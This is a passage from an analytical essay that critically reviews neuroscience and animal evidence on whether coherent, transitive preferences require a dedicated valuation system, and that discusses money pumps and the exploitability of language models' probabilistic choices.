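A patient with no preferences could also pass. In Yu's simulations, a person who tossed a coin for every choice passed 80 percent of the time. If all 13 patients had done this, the probability that none would exceed the limits in any of the three categories would be 0.8 to the 39th power, or about 1 in 6,000. Five of the 39 sets of rates did exceed the limits, so that figure doesn't quite apply to the published results, and the choice rates themselves are better evidence.

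Yu and colleagues published full choice rates for the four patients who made significantly more cyclical choices than healthy people, and who were therefore the most likely to have been choosing at random. With each patient's items ranked by how often the patient chose them, the higher-ranked item won more than half the time in 108 of the 120 pairings. This overstates the patients' consistency, because the ranking comes from the same choices. Even with random choices, the higher-ranked item would win most of the time in roughly 70 percent of the pairings. But in 53 of the 120, the higher-ranked item won at least 80 percent of the time, and 15 random choices between two items give a split that lopsided less than 4 percent of the time. Most of these patients clearly liked some items better than others.

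The evidence is weaker for one of the four patients. This patient's rates for chocolate bars ranged from 47 to 80 percent, and a standard chi-square test on them gives no good reason to reject random choice (P is about 0.3). Yu's thesis reports that the probability of random choice was below one in a million for every patient in every category. An ordinary significance test could not correctly give that figure for these rates. The figure may instead be the probability of getting exactly the observed rates, which is tiny for any result, even the most likely one under random choice. The patient's choices among gambles were more orderly, with one pairing at 93 percent, so this person may have had no strong preference among the chocolate bars.

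Data from another of the four patients show how majorities can be misleading. This patient chose the second-ranked gamble over the fourth 10 times out of 15, the fourth over the third 8 times, and the third over the second 8 times. These majorities form a cycle, so the patient's choice rates violate weak stochastic transitivity. But two of the majorities are only 8 to 7, and the three rates add up to 1.73, which is below the limit of 2.

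### Noise in the decision

Yu and colleagues also measured how variable the choices were, using a drift diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers evidence about two options until there is enough to decide. The process is like a marker moving between two lines, one for each option. On average the marker drifts towards the better option, but random jolts push it back and forth, and the person chooses the option whose line it reaches first. If the options are close in value, the drift is weak, so decisions take longer and the marker more often reaches the wrong line.

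In this study's version of the model, the strength of the drift depended on how far apart the two items were in the person's own average ranking. The noise parameter, which is the size of the random jolts, averaged 0.12 in the VMF patients, 0.09 in healthy people and 0.07 in people with other frontal damage. It was significantly higher in the VMF patients than in either other group, though the difference from healthy people was only narrowly significant (P = 0.047). No other parameter differed significantly. Noisier decisions should also be faster, and when the VMF patients chose an item they usually ranked lower, they took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for healthy people.

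The extra noise could mean several things, because the model can only be fitted if one of its quantities is fixed in advance. The researchers fixed the distance to the lines, which represents how much evidence a person requires before choosing. Increasing the noise by a third at that distance is mathematically equivalent to leaving the noise unchanged and reducing both the distance and the drift by a quarter. The patients might therefore have required less evidence and gathered it more slowly, without any extra noise.

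Peters and D'Esposito (2020), in *The drift diffusion model as the choice rule*, found some support for reduced caution. They fitted a similar model to risky choices by nine patients with damage in nearly the same area and 19 other people, and let the distance vary. The patients required less evidence than the others. The patients still responded to value, since in both groups a model in which value affects the drift explained more than 98 percent of trials better than a model in which it doesn't.

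In the mixture model, a person's ranking changes between choices, whereas in the drift diffusion model, as Yu and colleagues used it, the ranking stays fixed and random noise disturbs each comparison. Under either model, a patient could choose one painting in the morning and the other in the afternoon. The results support the idea that the patients' choices are more variable, but they don't show whether the patients' values change or their comparisons of stable values are unreliable.

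### Cycles in the patients and the frontal controls

To check that these patients resembled those in earlier studies, the researchers mixed in a second set of 10 or 11 items per category and showed each pair from that set once. They counted cyclical choices the way Henri-Bhargava and colleagues had counted errors. The rates of 9.93 percent for VMF patients and 5.71 percent for healthy people come from this second set.

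The difference between these rates is less certain than its P-value of 0.05 suggests, because the test was one-tailed and counted only a difference in the expected direction. The researchers justified the one-tailed test with the earlier findings, but a two-tailed test would have given about 0.10. An analysis that compared all three groups together did find a significant difference (P = 0.016). A few patients accounted for much of the group's excess of cyclical choices. Four made significantly more of them than healthy people did, or three after correcting for multiple comparisons. Their damage was not noticeably larger than the other patients', and it was not in a noticeably different place.

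The result for people with other frontal damage is harder to explain. Their rate of 9.09 percent was also significantly higher than that of healthy people, whereas damage outside the VMF had no such effect in the earlier studies. Yu and colleagues suggest that the gambles may have raised the rate, since other frontal areas are involved in decisions about risk. In Yu's thesis, this group made cyclical choices among artworks only 4.73 percent of the time, close to the healthy rate of 3.64 percent, and did significantly worse on gambles than on artworks. But the published analysis found no sign that the differences between groups depended on the category, so this explanation is only a guess.

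The frontal control group also had the lowest noise parameter of the three groups but nearly the most cycles, which is not what we would expect if noise causes cycles. Slower choices may explain part of the mismatch, because they can lower the model's noise estimate, and this group typically took 3.4 seconds to choose, compared with 1.9 for the VMF patients. Within the VMF group, patients with more noise did tend to make more cyclical choices (a correlation of 0.67), but the relationship was not significant across all participants. With only ten people in the frontal control group, the experiment provides little evidence that the VMF matters more for steady preferences than the rest of the frontal lobes do.

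### Cycles that the test can miss

The triangle inequality only detects cycles that a person follows often enough. Someone who follows a cycle on two-thirds of occasions for each pair has the same rates as the adviser and passes. With 15 repetitions, the test can miss stronger cycles too. By a rough calculation for three options, a person who followed a cycle 80 percent of the time would fail a significance test only a little more than half the time. Yu and colleagues note that researchers usually want at least 20 repetitions, but that longer testing would have been a burden for older people with brain injuries. Missed cycles are less of a concern for the 34 sets of rates that met the inequalities outright, because only 5 percent of all possible sets do so.

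A more basic objection is that any test that uses only choice rates can miss intransitive preferences. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, replied to Regenwetter and colleagues with an imaginary person who answers the same three questions in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds this person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other 34 they make the opposite choices, which also form a cycle. Every round is intransitive, yet the person passes because the rates are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.34, and 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 is 0.98, which is below the limit of 1. Someone who follows the first cycle half the time and the ranking ACB the other half also passes, since 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 is exactly 1.

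Birnbaum would look at whole rounds of answers instead of separate rates. He assumes that within a round a person has one set of true preferences, which may or may not be transitive, and sometimes makes a mistake in expressing them. If the researcher asks each question twice in a round, they can estimate how common mistakes are from how often the two answers disagree, and then estimate how often the person's true preferences are circular. In another invented example, the rates satisfy the triangle inequality, but his model fits the answers well only if the person's true preferences are circular in about two-thirds of rounds.

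This objection weakens the patient result without overturning it. Yu and colleagues wanted to test the theory that patients without working values fall back on fixed habits or rules, which would produce the same cycle every time, and their test is good at detecting such a cycle. Birnbaum's first example would describe a patient only if the patient had circular preferences that regularly reversed direction, and it is hard to see why brain damage would cause this. A patient who sometimes uses a rule like Tversky's and sometimes follows a ranking is more plausible. The data are public and include several repetitions of each pair in every block, so researchers could look for such patterns.

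### Whether rational choice needs the region

Yu and colleagues conclude that people need the VMF to have strong and reliable preferences, but not to be rational decision-makers. The claim about preferences is reasonable, though it rests on modest differences between small groups. The claim about rationality is true only in a narrow sense of "rational", in which each choice must follow some ranking but that ranking may change at any time.

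The adviser's ranking changed because she was in a different building. The patients saw the same five Monets throughout and learned nothing between choices that gave them a reason to change their minds. Someone whose ranking keeps shifting like this can pass the test and still struggle to carry out a plan. Phineas Gage, who dropped each plan for a more promising one, might have passed easily.

The experiment also tested only one requirement of rational choice. Participants had to pick one item in each pair, so their answers could not show whether their preferences were complete. The experiment did not test whether the patients' choices among gambles maximized expected utility.

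The experiment also shows only that people can choose transitively after damage to part of the region. Most of the patients had years to adapt, with a median of about ten years since injury. Other areas may have taken over some of the lost function, or the surviving parts of the VMF may have, as Yu's thesis suggests. A healthy person who suddenly lost the whole region might do worse.

Step 2 of the argument from patients to AI, that the patients' choices are incoherent, therefore needs rewording. Their choices often don't fit one stable ranking, and neither do those of healthy people, though they come closer. There is no good evidence that the patients have circular preferences. Shifting rankings could also explain their GARP violations in the experiment with juice and chocolate, but nobody seems to have repeated that experiment with enough rounds to find out.

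The VMF might also make people's choices more consistent without computing what the options are worth. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may remember having chosen A over B and do so again. If the damage weakens this habit, patients have to decide afresh each time, and their ordinary uncertainty makes their choices vary. Healthy people would then look more consistent partly because they repeat earlier choices.

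The researchers tried to make earlier answers hard to remember by spacing out repetitions of the same pair, switching the items between left and right, and changing which choices came just before and after. But most choices in each category involved the same five items, so people could easily have remembered some of their answers. The 2012 experiment found no link between memory scores and preference errors, but it presented each pair only once, so participants had no earlier answer to repeat.

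Later research gives some support to the related idea that the vmPFC helps people stick with what they have already chosen. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) reports a task in which participants worked towards a goal step by step and could abandon it for a better one. Healthy people tended to hold on to their goals too long. Among 26 patients with brain damage, those with vmPFC damage were less committed to their goals and did better at the task as a result. Steadier choices therefore do not always indicate better valuation.

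No one appears to have repeated Yu and colleagues' test with new patients. Messimeris and colleagues accept the test's conclusion in their review, and add that variable preferences might help explain why studies of patience and risk-taking after vmPFC damage disagree. If patients' answers vary more from one occasion to the next, small studies will more often get different results by chance.

The closest later evidence points the other way. In *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people with medial prefrontal damage, 17 people with damage elsewhere and 71 healthy people to choose between small rewards now and larger ones later. Their model described each person's impatience as a range, and a wider range meant a less certain preference. The people with medial prefrontal damage were more impatient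 than healthy people but not significantly less certain. The people with damage elsewhere were the least certain.

This result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one. Many people in the medial prefrontal group had damage above the VMF, and people can use calculation to choose between amounts of money at different delays, but not to choose between two Monets. The evidence that the two groups were equally certain was also weak, because the data were less than three times as likely if the groups didn't differ as if they did. But the study had more than twice as many patients as the experiment by Yu and colleagues, and it should have found some sign of instability if VMF damage made every kind of preference much less stable.

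## What "dedicated valuation system" can mean, and which meaning the evidence supports

Step 4 of the argument from patients to AI is the claim that coherence requires a dedicated valuation system. That phrase could mean a single brain region, in which case anyone who lost the region would lose coherent preferences. It could mean a common scale on which several regions together place each option so that the person can compare them. Or it could mean any mechanism whose choices fit a ranking, however it works.

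If any mechanism counts as a dedicated valuation system, step 4 is true but nearly trivial, because an agent that chooses consistently must contain something that makes it do so. That mechanism might be its general reasoning, so we would have no grounds for step 5, the claim that a capable AI may lack coherent preferences because it lacks the system. Step 5 requires a system separable from reasoning, which means either a single region (or its equivalent in a machine) or a common scale.

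If one region were dedicated to valuation, the VMF would be the obvious candidate, yet patients with VMF damage still made transitive choices. Yu and colleagues therefore doubt that the VMF is the only region critical to choices about value. They think it more likely that several regions contribute and that the others can compensate for the loss. They also expect transitive choice to withstand damage to one part of the cortex because it matters so much for survival. The survival argument is speculation, and the rest of their interpretation depends on what damage to one region can prove.

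### What a dissociation can prove

When brain damage impairs one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call the pattern a single dissociation. It suggests that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, but the impaired ability may simply be harder. For example, a person with slightly blurred vision can read headlines but not footnotes, even though both tasks use the same parts of the eye, because smaller print requires sharper vision.

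A double dissociation rules out this explanation. If one patient fails task A but passes task B, and another patient with different damage does the reverse, neither task can be the harder one for everybody. For step 4, the reverse pattern would be a person who reasons badly but has normally steady preferences. The 2012 experiment on preference and perception came closest, because its frontal patients without VMF damage had steadier preferences than the VMF patients despite mediocre general scores. But the VMF patients' general scores were no better, so the two groups did not show opposite patterns.

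Even a double dissociation would not show that two abilities depend on entirely separate systems. One piano can lose its low strings and another its high strings, although low and high notes share the same pedals and soundboard.

Compensation makes both patterns harder to interpret. If other regions take over from a damaged one, an ability that used to depend on the damaged region will look as though it never did. Uneven recovery can also create a dissociation. Suppose an injury disturbs both reasoning and preference, but only reasoning recovers. A researcher who tests the patient ten years after the injury will find only the problem with preference.

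Animal experiments can reduce this difficulty by switching a region off for a short time. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, offered mice different juices in varying amounts and used light to silence the lateral orbital area, which is part of the mouse's orbitofrontal cortex. The relative value of the juices then changed erratically, and the mice's choices became more variable. This disruption was dramatic, while the patients' was modest. The difference may be because the patients' brains had years to adapt, but differences between the species or in the extent of the damage could also explain it. The mice's choices look more like unstable preferences than circular ones.

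### Neurons that ignore the alternative

The best evidence for a common scale comes from single neurons. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. In 2006 they described neurons whose firing tracked the value of a juice on offer. In 2008 they found that this response did not depend on which other juice was available, a property they called invariance for changes of menu.

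Without this property, assigning values would not prevent choice cycles. Suppose juice A is always worth 4 and juice C is always worth 3, but juice B is worth 5 next to A and only 2 next to C. The monkey will choose B over A, A over C, and C over B.

These neurons might respond to some physical feature of the juice, such as its quantity, instead of its value. A *Correction* (McDannald, Esber and colleagues, 2014) to an article that had raised this possibility acknowledges the strongest evidence against it. The relative strength of the neurons' responses to two juices varied from session to session along with the monkey's relative preference for them. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021) similarly reports that when monkeys grew tired of one reward faster than another, orbitofrontal responses changed in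 line with the drop in value that the monkeys' choices revealed.

The neurons do respond to context in another way, by adapting to the range of values available (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017, *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*). A neuron might fire at its maximum rate for four drops of juice when four is the most the monkey ever gets, but at half that rate for the same four drops when eight are possible. The order of the responses stays the same if they shrink in proportion for all the juices, but if the range widens for only one juice, the rest of the circuit has to correct for the change or the monkey's preferences will shift.

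In people, imaging can show whether very different goods affect the same area. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a review, describes an experiment by Chib and colleagues in which activity in one part of the vmPFC tracked what participants would pay for snacks, trinkets and monetary gambles. The largest cluster of activity in the bidding studies that Newton-Fenner and colleagues pooled was there too, as we would expect if the brain values different goods on a common scale. But a scanner averages over many neurons, so one active spot could contain separate groups of neurons for food and for money.

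Even single neurons may not encode the value of a whole option. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, showed monkeys options with a separate cue for each attribute and tracked where the animals looked. Orbitofrontal neurons encoded the value of the attribute the monkey was attending to, regardless of the option's other attributes.

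Comparing attribute by attribute does not have to produce cycles. Suppose option A scores a₁ and a₂ on two attributes and option B scores b₁ and b₂. Adding up the differences gives the same answer as comparing the totals:

(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) = (a₁ + a₂) − (b₁ + b₂).

An agent that always counts every attribute, with the same weights, will therefore choose transitively even if it never works out what a whole option is worth. Its choices can become intransitive when it changes the weights or skips attributes, like the car buyer who looked at speed for one pair and safety for the next. So coherent choice does not require computing a value for each option. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a systematic review, lists whether people always compute such values as one of the field's unresolved controversies.

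### Damage to the hippocampus and striatum

If coherent preferences depended only on the VMF, damage to the hippocampus should not disrupt them. In *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017) compared 31 people who had epilepsy and hippocampal damage with 30 people whose epilepsy arose outside the temporal lobe and 30 healthy people. Each participant repeatedly chose between two candy bars. The researchers then counted how many sets of three bars produced a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 percent of sets.

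| Group | Cycles among candy bars | Cycles when picking the larger number |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal damage (31 people) | 6.07% | 0.50% |
| Epilepsy arising elsewhere (30 people) | 3.37% | 1.00% |
| Healthy (30 people) | 2.75% | 0.14% |

Among the 16 hippocampal patients with usable scans, those with more damage made more inconsistent choices (a correlation of 0.68). As in the early VMF studies, each cycle could reflect either circular or unstable preferences. The comparison task was also a weak control. Hardly anyone misjudges which of two numbers is larger, so patients who struggle with difficult comparisons in general could still have done well on it.

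*The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* (Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues, 2019) used a better control, in which participants made easy and hard judgments about whether a cloud of flickering dots was mostly blue or mostly yellow. Six people with amnesia from hippocampal damage were as accurate as 14 healthy people, and about as fast. The same patients' choices between foods followed the values they had given the foods earlier, but less closely than healthy people's did, and took almost twice as long. VMF patients choose at normal speed, so the two kinds of damage seem to disturb preference in different ways.

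Bakkour and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus helps people produce evidence about what they want, for instance by imagining how each snack would taste. The amnesic patients may have kept searching for such evidence without finding it. Enkavi and colleagues tested whether their own patients contradicted earlier choices simply because they had forgotten them. Cycles were more common when the three choices came further apart in the experiment, but this was equally true of every group, so forgetting does not explain why the patients did worse.

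Patients can also fail the same task for different reasons. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* notes that patients with hippocampal damage also do badly on the Iowa gambling task, but they develop no preference for any deck, whereas patients with ventromedial damage favour the decks with large wins.

The hippocampal results are evidence against a single valuation region, and they also make it harder to separate valuation from the rest of thought. The hippocampus supports memory and imagination in general, so part of what keeps preferences steady is not specific to value. But the six amnesic patients had verbal IQs from 88 to 131, which is further evidence that high scores on reasoning tests do not guarantee consistent choice.

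Activity in the striatum also tracks value, but Yu and colleagues knew of no study testing whether striatal damage makes preferences more variable. According to Messimeris and colleagues, people normally work harder for larger rewards, but VMF damage moderately weakens this adjustment, and damage to the ventral striatum and the neighbouring pallidum abolishes it. So at least one kind of value-guided behaviour depends more on the striatum than on the VMF. But working harder for a reward differs from choosing between rewards, so the striatum's role in coherent preference is still speculative.

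The VMF may not be a single unit either. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* describes 25 patients with vmPFC damage who chose whether to exert effort for rewards that went to themselves or to someone else. Damage to the inner part of the region made people less willing to help, while damage further out made them more willing than patients with damage elsewhere.

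### Values that depend on a combination

VMF damage might disturb only certain kinds of valuation. *Under construction*, a review by Vaidya and Fellows (2020), describes an experiment from Fellows's laboratory that used invented objects with several visible attributes. The participants were 12 people with VMF damage, 12 with other frontal damage and 24 healthy people. In one condition, each attribute had its own value, and participants could add up the values. In the other, an object's value depended on how two attributes combined. The VMF patients chose normally when they could add up the values but badly when they had to judge the combination.

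The two conditions can differ in more than difficulty. Suppose a red object is valuable with a long tail and worthless with a short one, and the reverse holds for a blue object. No separate scores for color and tail length can add up to these values, because a long tail would have to score higher than a short one for red objects and lower for blue ones. Someone who can only add such scores will therefore fail, however careful they are.

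The same review discusses two studies of more familiar choices. When choosing between politicians, VMF patients gave less weight than other people to how competent a candidate looked, but about the same weight to attractiveness. When judging paintings, they gave less weight to emotion and normal weight to simpler visual qualities such as balance. Vaidya and Fellows suggest that people may have to combine several details, such as the figures' expressions and what is happening in the scene, to judge a quality like emotion.

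Preferences can be coherent even if they leave out an attribute. A voter who never considers competence can still rank all the candidates by looks, and will pass any test of transitivity. Preferences become unstable only if the attribute counts on some occasions and not on others. This may explain why VMF patients can make peculiar choices in daily life yet seem fairly consistent in the laboratory. It also narrows the claim that the VMF is the valuation system, because the patients could add up separate values without an intact VMF.

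The findings on unstable preferences are less consistent. Vaidya and Fellows report that in one of their experiments, VMF damage did not make choices between artworks more random. They suggest that people can judge a painting by looking at it, whereas judging a food means remembering how it tastes. But Yu and colleagues also used paintings, and their VMF patients did choose more variably overall.

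### Better bets after damage

If the VMF only supplied values, damage to it should loosen the link between what an option is worth and what a person does. Manohar and colleagues found a patient in whom the link was tighter than normal. MJ, a 59-year-old man, had damage to the vmPFC on both sides from a head injury 29 years earlier. The researchers compared him with 33 healthy people and a group with medial prefrontal damage on one side. (The paper's abstract puts this group at 17 people, but its results and methods give 16.)

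On each of up to 160 turns, participants chose red or blue and then bet between £1 and £20 on their choice. Each colour won either 70 or 30 percent of the time, and these chances changed every 8 or 16 turns. They changed independently for each colour, so both colours could be likely to win at once, or both unlikely. A sensible bet therefore depended only on how likely the chosen colour was to win.

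Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one, and they bet less when the colour they had rejected also looked good. The group with one-sided damage did not show this second bias. MJ showed it to a normal degree, but his previous bets influenced him less than usual. His bets also followed the chosen colour's chance of winning more closely than healthy people's did. He won £114, more than anyone else, although he picked winning colours no more often than they did.

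The other patients had weaker biases but won less, about £8 on average compared with £14 for healthy people, and they placed larger bets overall. MJ's success is only one case, and a violent head injury can cause damage that scans do not show. Manohar and colleagues caution that his brain may have reorganized over the decades. Outside the laboratory, he can take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu, much as EVR did.

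The result fits the earlier suggestion that the VMF may keep choices steady by carrying over past decisions rather than by computing values. This would help in a stable situation, where yesterday's choice between two paintings is a good guide to today's, but it would hurt someone who ought to judge each bet afresh. Damage to the VMF could therefore make preferences less steady and bets more rational. However, *Excitatory stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduces cognitive gambling biases via improved feedback learning* reports that increasing activity in the region can also reduce biases, which complicates this account. The two studies measured different biases, so neither result shows that the VMF makes people more or less rational in general.

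### Coherent choice in worms and flies

Conversely, animals with very simple nervous systems can make coherent choices with little or no intelligence. Katzen and colleagues applied GARP to the choices of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. They held each worm by the middle where two streams of bacteria met, one a species on which worms grow quickly and the other a species on which they grow less well. The worm could swing its head into either stream, and the researchers used electrodes to count its throat contractions, called pumps, as it fed.

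The experiment treated pumps as money, so a food's price was the number of pumps a worm needed to swallow a given amount. Doubling the density of the bacteria in a stream halved the price. The researchers tested 203 worms at seven combinations of prices. About half of the worms had previously fed on both foods. At equal prices, worms spent most of their pumps on the better food, but they switched to the poorer one when the better food became expensive enough.

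Neither group violated GARP, but the test was very easy to pass. Simulated worms that fed at random passed 87 percent of the time. The researchers therefore used their data to predict what worms would choose in a stricter test with 11 price combinations, which random feeding would pass only 6 percent of the time. The predicted choices passed in at least 98 percent of simulations, but no real worms took that test.

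The worms' feeding rule explains the prediction. As a food becomes relatively cheaper, they spend a larger share of their pumps on it. The inconsistent fruit buyer from the first section did the opposite, spending 2 of 8 dollars on apples when they were cheap and 6 of 8 when they were expensive. Katzen and colleagues prove that an animal with the worms' rule can't violate GARP when there are two goods. Suppose the better food is cheaper on Tuesday than on Monday, and the poorer food is more expensive. On Tuesday the worm spends at least as large a share of its pumps on the better food and gets more from each pump, so it eats more of the better food and less of the poorer one. To violate GARP, it would have to eat less of the better food and more of the poorer one.

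The worm does not need anything like reasoning to follow the rule. Katzen and colleagues propose that sensory neurons make its head swing further towards the better food, so that it spends longer feeding there. They recorded from AWC, one of 12 pairs of neurons that sense food. Its activity seemed to signal changes in food quality, and matched neither the utility of what the worm ate nor the value of either food. The worm's choices fit a utility function, but nobody has yet found that function inside the worm, though the other 11 pairs might carry a value signal between them. It is also unclear what the worm is maximizing, since its choices maximize neither the amount it eats nor, apparently, its growth.

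Each worm faced only one combination of prices, and the researchers analysed the averages, so the result describes a typical worm. Individual worms might have been less consistent. Katzen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which worms' choices between pairs of odours were mostly transitive, with a considerable number of exceptions.

Katzen and colleagues describe a simpler example with more options, in which male fruit flies chose between females from ten inbred strains. The choices put all ten strains in one transitive order. If a coin toss had settled each of the 45 pairs, such an order would have appeared about once in ten million attempts. The choices did not involve amounts or prices, so they could not show whether the flies maximize utility as GARP defines it. The same article lists slime moulds, which have no neurons, among the organisms that choose transitively.

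Coherent choice in a small domain therefore requires neither a cortex nor reasoning. This supports part of step 3, because an ability that worms have can't always be a by-product of intelligence. But it doesn't show that intelligence can fail to produce coherence. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature without thinking, but a person can also do it by thinking about when to open the window. Only agents that reason well but choose inconsistently could show that reasoning is not enough, and the patients are imperfect examples of such agents.

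The animals also faced far fewer kinds of choice than people, who compare things as different as holidays and kitchen repairs. A worm that divides its time between two foods can manage with one steering rule, and a fly could rank mates by how strongly they trigger a single response. An agent with a separate rule for each pair of 100 options would need 4,950 rules that agree with one another, but with a common scale it would need only 100 values. This economy is a good reason to expect a common scale in an agent with broad preferences, and to look for one inside language models. It does not rule out an agent that keeps its choices consistent by remembering them or by reasoning about them.

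## Whether inconsistent choosers can be exploited, and what that implies for capable agents

According to a well-known argument about AI, capable agents will end up choosing consistently because inconsistency makes them lose things they value. The argument begins with the money pump, which works better on some kinds of inconsistency than on others.

### Three traders

Suppose a dealer swaps three prints, A, B and C, with customers who each own one of them. The dealer offers C to anyone holding A, B to anyone holding C, and A to anyone holding B, and charges $1 per swap. Customers accept whenever they prefer the print on offer. They learn nothing from earlier swaps, and the fee is small compared with how strongly they prefer one print to another at that moment.

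A steady cycler prefers print A to print B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, the cycler pays a dollar to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to get A back. Every three swaps leave the cycler with the original print and 3 dollars less, so 100 swaps cost 100 dollars.

Someone with stable preferences likes print A best, then B, then C. Starting with C, they pay the dealer a dollar to swap it for B and another dollar to swap B for A, then refuse every further offer. The dealer earns at most 2 dollars, and the person ends up with their favourite print.

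A waverer also has a transitive ranking at every offer, but the ranking is picked afresh each time, with all six possible rankings equally likely. Three of the six place the offered print above the one the waverer holds, so the waverer accepts half of all offers. After 100 offers, the waverer has paid about 50 dollars and owns a print that is, on average, no better than the first.

So having transitive preferences at each moment does not protect a trader from exploitation. The waverer fits the mixture model exactly and still loses money, at half the cycler's rate. Yu and colleagues illustrate the danger of intransitive preferences with a ticket seller who repeatedly charges a fan to swap their ticket for one to see a newly preferred artist. Their patients passed the test of transitivity, but the seller could still make money from anyone whose favourite artist keeps changing.

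Milder wavering costs less. Suppose there are only two prints, and at each offer the trader prefers A with probability p. In the long run the trader holds A for a share p of the time and gives it up with probability 1 − p, and holds B for the rest of the time and gives it up with probability p. The share of offers accepted is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This gives 50 fees in 100 offers if p is 0.5, 18 if p is 0.9, and 2 if p is 0.99. One of the patients with the most cyclical choices picked one chocolate bar over another 10 times out of 15. At that rate, a person who never noticed the exploitation would pay about 44 fees in 100 offers.

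The dealer's profit also depends on the size of the fee. Suppose that at each offer, the difference between what the two prints are worth to a waverer is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to +10 dollars. With a 1-dollar fee, the waverer accepts 45 percent of offers, and the dealer makes 45 dollars from 100 of them. A 5-dollar fee cuts acceptance to 25 percent but earns the dealer 125 dollars. At 10 dollars, the waverer never accepts. Someone for whom this difference varies by only a few pennies can therefore lose only a few pennies per swap, and people waver most between things they like about equally.

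It is also debatable whether someone who keeps paying to swap back and forth has been cheated. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't been money-pumped, because they wanted to be in Paris for a while. If a person's tastes really do change and the offers come once a year, each swap may be worth its fee, but it is hard to see what the person gets for the money if the offers come once a minute.

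### Foresight, memory and fixed rules

The cycler above treats each offer as if it were the last. The example is therefore a weak criticism of cyclic preferences, since the cycler's mistake might be a failure to plan. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes such arguments as being about a clever bookie who knows no more than the victim. Gustafsson likewise requires that the victim know every offer in advance.

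A cycler who knows that three offers are coming can work backwards. At the third, they would swap B for A. If they took B at the second offer, they would end up with A after paying three fees, and they would rather keep C. So they accept C at the first offer and decline the second, having paid one dollar for a print they prefer to A.

Gustafsson answers with a different set of offers, which he calls the Upfront Money Pump. The cycler owns A, and the dealer first asks for a dollar to leave them alone with it. If they refuse, the dealer will offer B for A at no charge, and if they refuse that too, C for A. The cycler foresees that they would take C at the last offer, so the second offer is really a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and paying a dollar to keep A. The cycler prefers to keep A, so their foresight leads them to pay, although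 they could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Gustafsson assumes the agent's preferences stay constant, so his argument does not cover the waverer, who does benefit from foresight. A waverer who knows that 100 offers are coming, and who cares only about which print they end up with, has little reason to pay for an early swap that later swaps will probably undo.

Memory protects both of them, if they use it to follow a rule such as "never take back a print you have given up".

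| Trader | Fees in 100 offers, no memory | Fees in 100 offers, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steady cycler | 100 | 2 |
| Stable ranker | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| Waverer | about 50 | 2 at most |

One drawback of the rule is that after two swaps the cycler holds B and has to refuse A, which they like better. Philosophers use the term "resolute choice" for sticking to earlier decisions in this way, even when the chooser now prefers something else. Gustafsson rejects it as an escape from money pumps because he holds that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still available. He may be right about rationality, but the dealer still earns only 2 dollars from a resolute cycler. A more practical drawback is that the rule also stops people from going back for good reasons, as the traveller in Paris does.

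### Language models as traders

A large language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows what this means for choices. When *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) requires a model to state its choice in a single token, the selection follows a standard economic model called conditional logit. Each option has a score u, and the model picks A over B with probability

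1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

If A's score is 2.2 higher than B's, the model picks A about 90 percent of the time. It wavers mildly, and would pay about 18 fees if offered the choice 100 times.

Making the model always give its most probable answer removes the randomness from its choices, but can make them cyclic. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Simon Goldstein imagines a model that gives the ranking ABC a probability of 0.4, and BCA, CAB and CBA 0.2 each. The probability that it ranks A over B is then 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the probabilities for B over C and C over A are also 0.6. If the model always gives the likelier answer, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If it instead picks at random according to these probabilities, it will accept about 60 of 100 offers from a dealer who follows the cycle.

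The design of language models does not guarantee intransitive preferences, although Goldstein concludes that it does. If a single ranking has a probability above one half, the more likely answer to each comparison always agrees with it, so there is no cycle. A model that spreads its probability over many rankings can also avoid cycles. Under conditional logit with fixed scores, for example, the more likely answer is always the option with the higher score, so the preferences are transitive. Cycles can appear if the scores depend on how the question is asked, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that irrelevant features of the menu can affect the models' preferences.

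According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), Chadwick and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models' intransitive preferences leave them open to money pumps. More detailed evidence comes from forecasts, where the counterpart of a money pump is a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes someone lose at their own stated odds whatever happens. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return would fall in various ranges, and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning.

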